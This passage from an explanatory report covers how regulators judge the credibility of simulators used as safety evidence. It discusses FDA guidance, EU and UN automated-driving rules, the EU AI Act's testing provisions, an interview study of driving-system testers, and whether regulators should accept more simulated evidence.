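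In a presentation with the same title as the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) explains its nine steps. The manufacturer first states the question, the model's role in answering it and the risk. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but the manufacturer could ask whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. It then plans the evidence and explains why that evidence would be sufficient if the results came out as expected. It runs the tests only after this, then judges the results and writes a report.

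The FDA framework is broader than V&V 40, which implicitly assumes that engineers will compare the model with new, well-controlled laboratory tests. The FDA lists eight kinds of evidence, including results from patients, agreement with population data and how well the model fits the data used to calibrate it. A good fit to calibration data is much weaker evidence than a comparison with new data, as the example of the two triage desks showed.

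The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility a manufacturer's submission needs, and FDA describes its contents as recommendations, not legal requirements. It covers only models built from physics, physiology or other first principles, such as the equations of a virtual diabetes patient. It doesn't cover a language model simulating a patient or a generator fitted to hospital records. RAPS's *AI in drug development*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals, describes a separate FDA draft that applies similar steps to AI models in drug applications.

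### EU and UN rules for automated driving

EU law has credibility rules for simulators that help to win approval for a driverless vehicle. They are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The manufacturer must:

- define what the simulator is for and justify the difference it allows between simulated and real results
- check the code, estimate numerical errors and identify the inputs that affect the results most
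- compare the simulator with real measurements in a stated list of scenarios
- carry the uncertainties through to the final result and add safety margins where needed
- keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval.

The assessment then sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them, which is more than any test can show. In the braking example, good results at three speeds on a dry road did not reveal the 2.3-metre error on a wet one.

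These rules are in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the part on simulators unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving cars with that feature in unlimited numbers. The existing scheme for driverless vehicles limits registrations to 1,500 of each type a year.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) dates the adoption to June 24 and says the regulations take effect in January 2027. There are two regulations because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type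 before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says each country must implement the technical regulation through its own rules.

Both texts combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Manufacturers have to show that all three are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is sensible because a track test with a dummy also differs from a real street. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a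 system is safe enough for a stated use.

Regulation No. 185 gives no specific way to assess compliance with some of its requirements, according to a British paper from September 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. A second phase of work on the rules for credibility and testing has begun. Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have yet to agree on levels of credibility, safety margins or the qualifications authorities need to judge a simulator.

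### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much less specific about simulators and contains no procedure for validating one. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to test them before release. Providers must set metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing, which prevents them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the score. Driving systems that fall under EU vehicle-approval law are exempt from most of the Act, including this article.

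Article 60 allows providers of many high-risk systems to test them in real conditions before release, usually for up to six months, with an approved plan and the informed consent of the people involved. The 2024 text set obligations for the main group of high-risk systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

### What driving-system testers do in practice

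For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test driving systems at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered how the companies test and what limits their confidence in the results.

Testers choose the scenarios and the kind of test according to the function being tested, so parking needs different tests from motorway driving. None of the companies' plans followed a fixed sequence, but nearly all described starting in simulation, adding real software, hardware and vehicles in later tests, and returning to simulation when the software changes. The companies treat a simulator as suitable only for some purposes, because one that works for testing route planning may be useless for testing how a camera handles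 reflections.

The researchers sorted 13 problems into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the companies do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | Nobody knows when a collection covers enough rare situations | Add recorded and generated scenarios, with no established stopping point |
| Match between testing and use | A neural network behaves differently after engineers shrink it to fit the car's computer | Make simulators more realistic and repeat the simulated tests on the smaller network |
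| Running tests and recording results | A critical failure appears once and nobody can reproduce it | Improve remote access to vehicle data, with no general solution for reproducing failures |
| Deciding whether the evidence is enough | There is no agreed meaning of "safe enough" | Write structured safety arguments, with no generally effective solution |

The companies decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, measures of coverage, distance driven and engineers' experience. Two interviewees said that time and resources also affect how much testing they do, so a deadline can affect how much evidence supports a release.

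Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through people they already knew, and they relied on the interviewees' descriptions without inspecting any tests. The study is therefore good evidence that these problems exist in several large companies, but it can't show how common they are across the industry.

### Should regulators accept more simulated evidence?

The strongest reason to accept more evidence from simulators is that some necessary tests are impossible without them. Nobody can ethically jam a patient's insulin pump or send a child in front of a car, and no company can repeat 10,000 track tests after every software update. The FDA also set a precedent when it accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal trials. If regulators demanded physical tests for everything, companies would test fewer situations, and the ones they left out would often be the most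 dangerous.

The main objection is that the developer builds and checks the simulator and also benefits if the system passes. It chooses the scenarios, the calibration data and the acceptance limit. Even an honest team can fool itself. If it tries 20 tyre models against the same ten wet runs, the best match will be partly due to luck. The driving software and the simulator may also share a mistaken assumption, for example because the software was trained in the simulator. The software will then do well in every simulated test that depends on the mistake.

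The EU rules only partly address this. The manufacturer decides how closely the simulator must match reality, although it has to justify the threshold. The approval authority must assess the documents, but physical tests "of the complete integrated tool" are optional. After release, the manufacturer must report every year on whether the vehicles' performance is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports could expose a simulator that was wrong about common events, but evidence about rare harms would take years to collect, from cars already on the road.

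A regulator could get better evidence before release by choosing the test scenarios itself. The developer would submit a fixed version of its simulator, the regulator would pick new scenarios from the range the developer says the simulator covers, and the developer would hand over its predictions before anyone ran the track tests. The developer then couldn't tune the simulator to known cases. Even if the simulator stayed within the error limit in all of 20 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still be wrong in up to 14% of the scenarios in that range. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. The regulator would have to leave out any scenario too dangerous to stage, and for those the developer would need separate evidence about the brakes, the sensors and the way people move.
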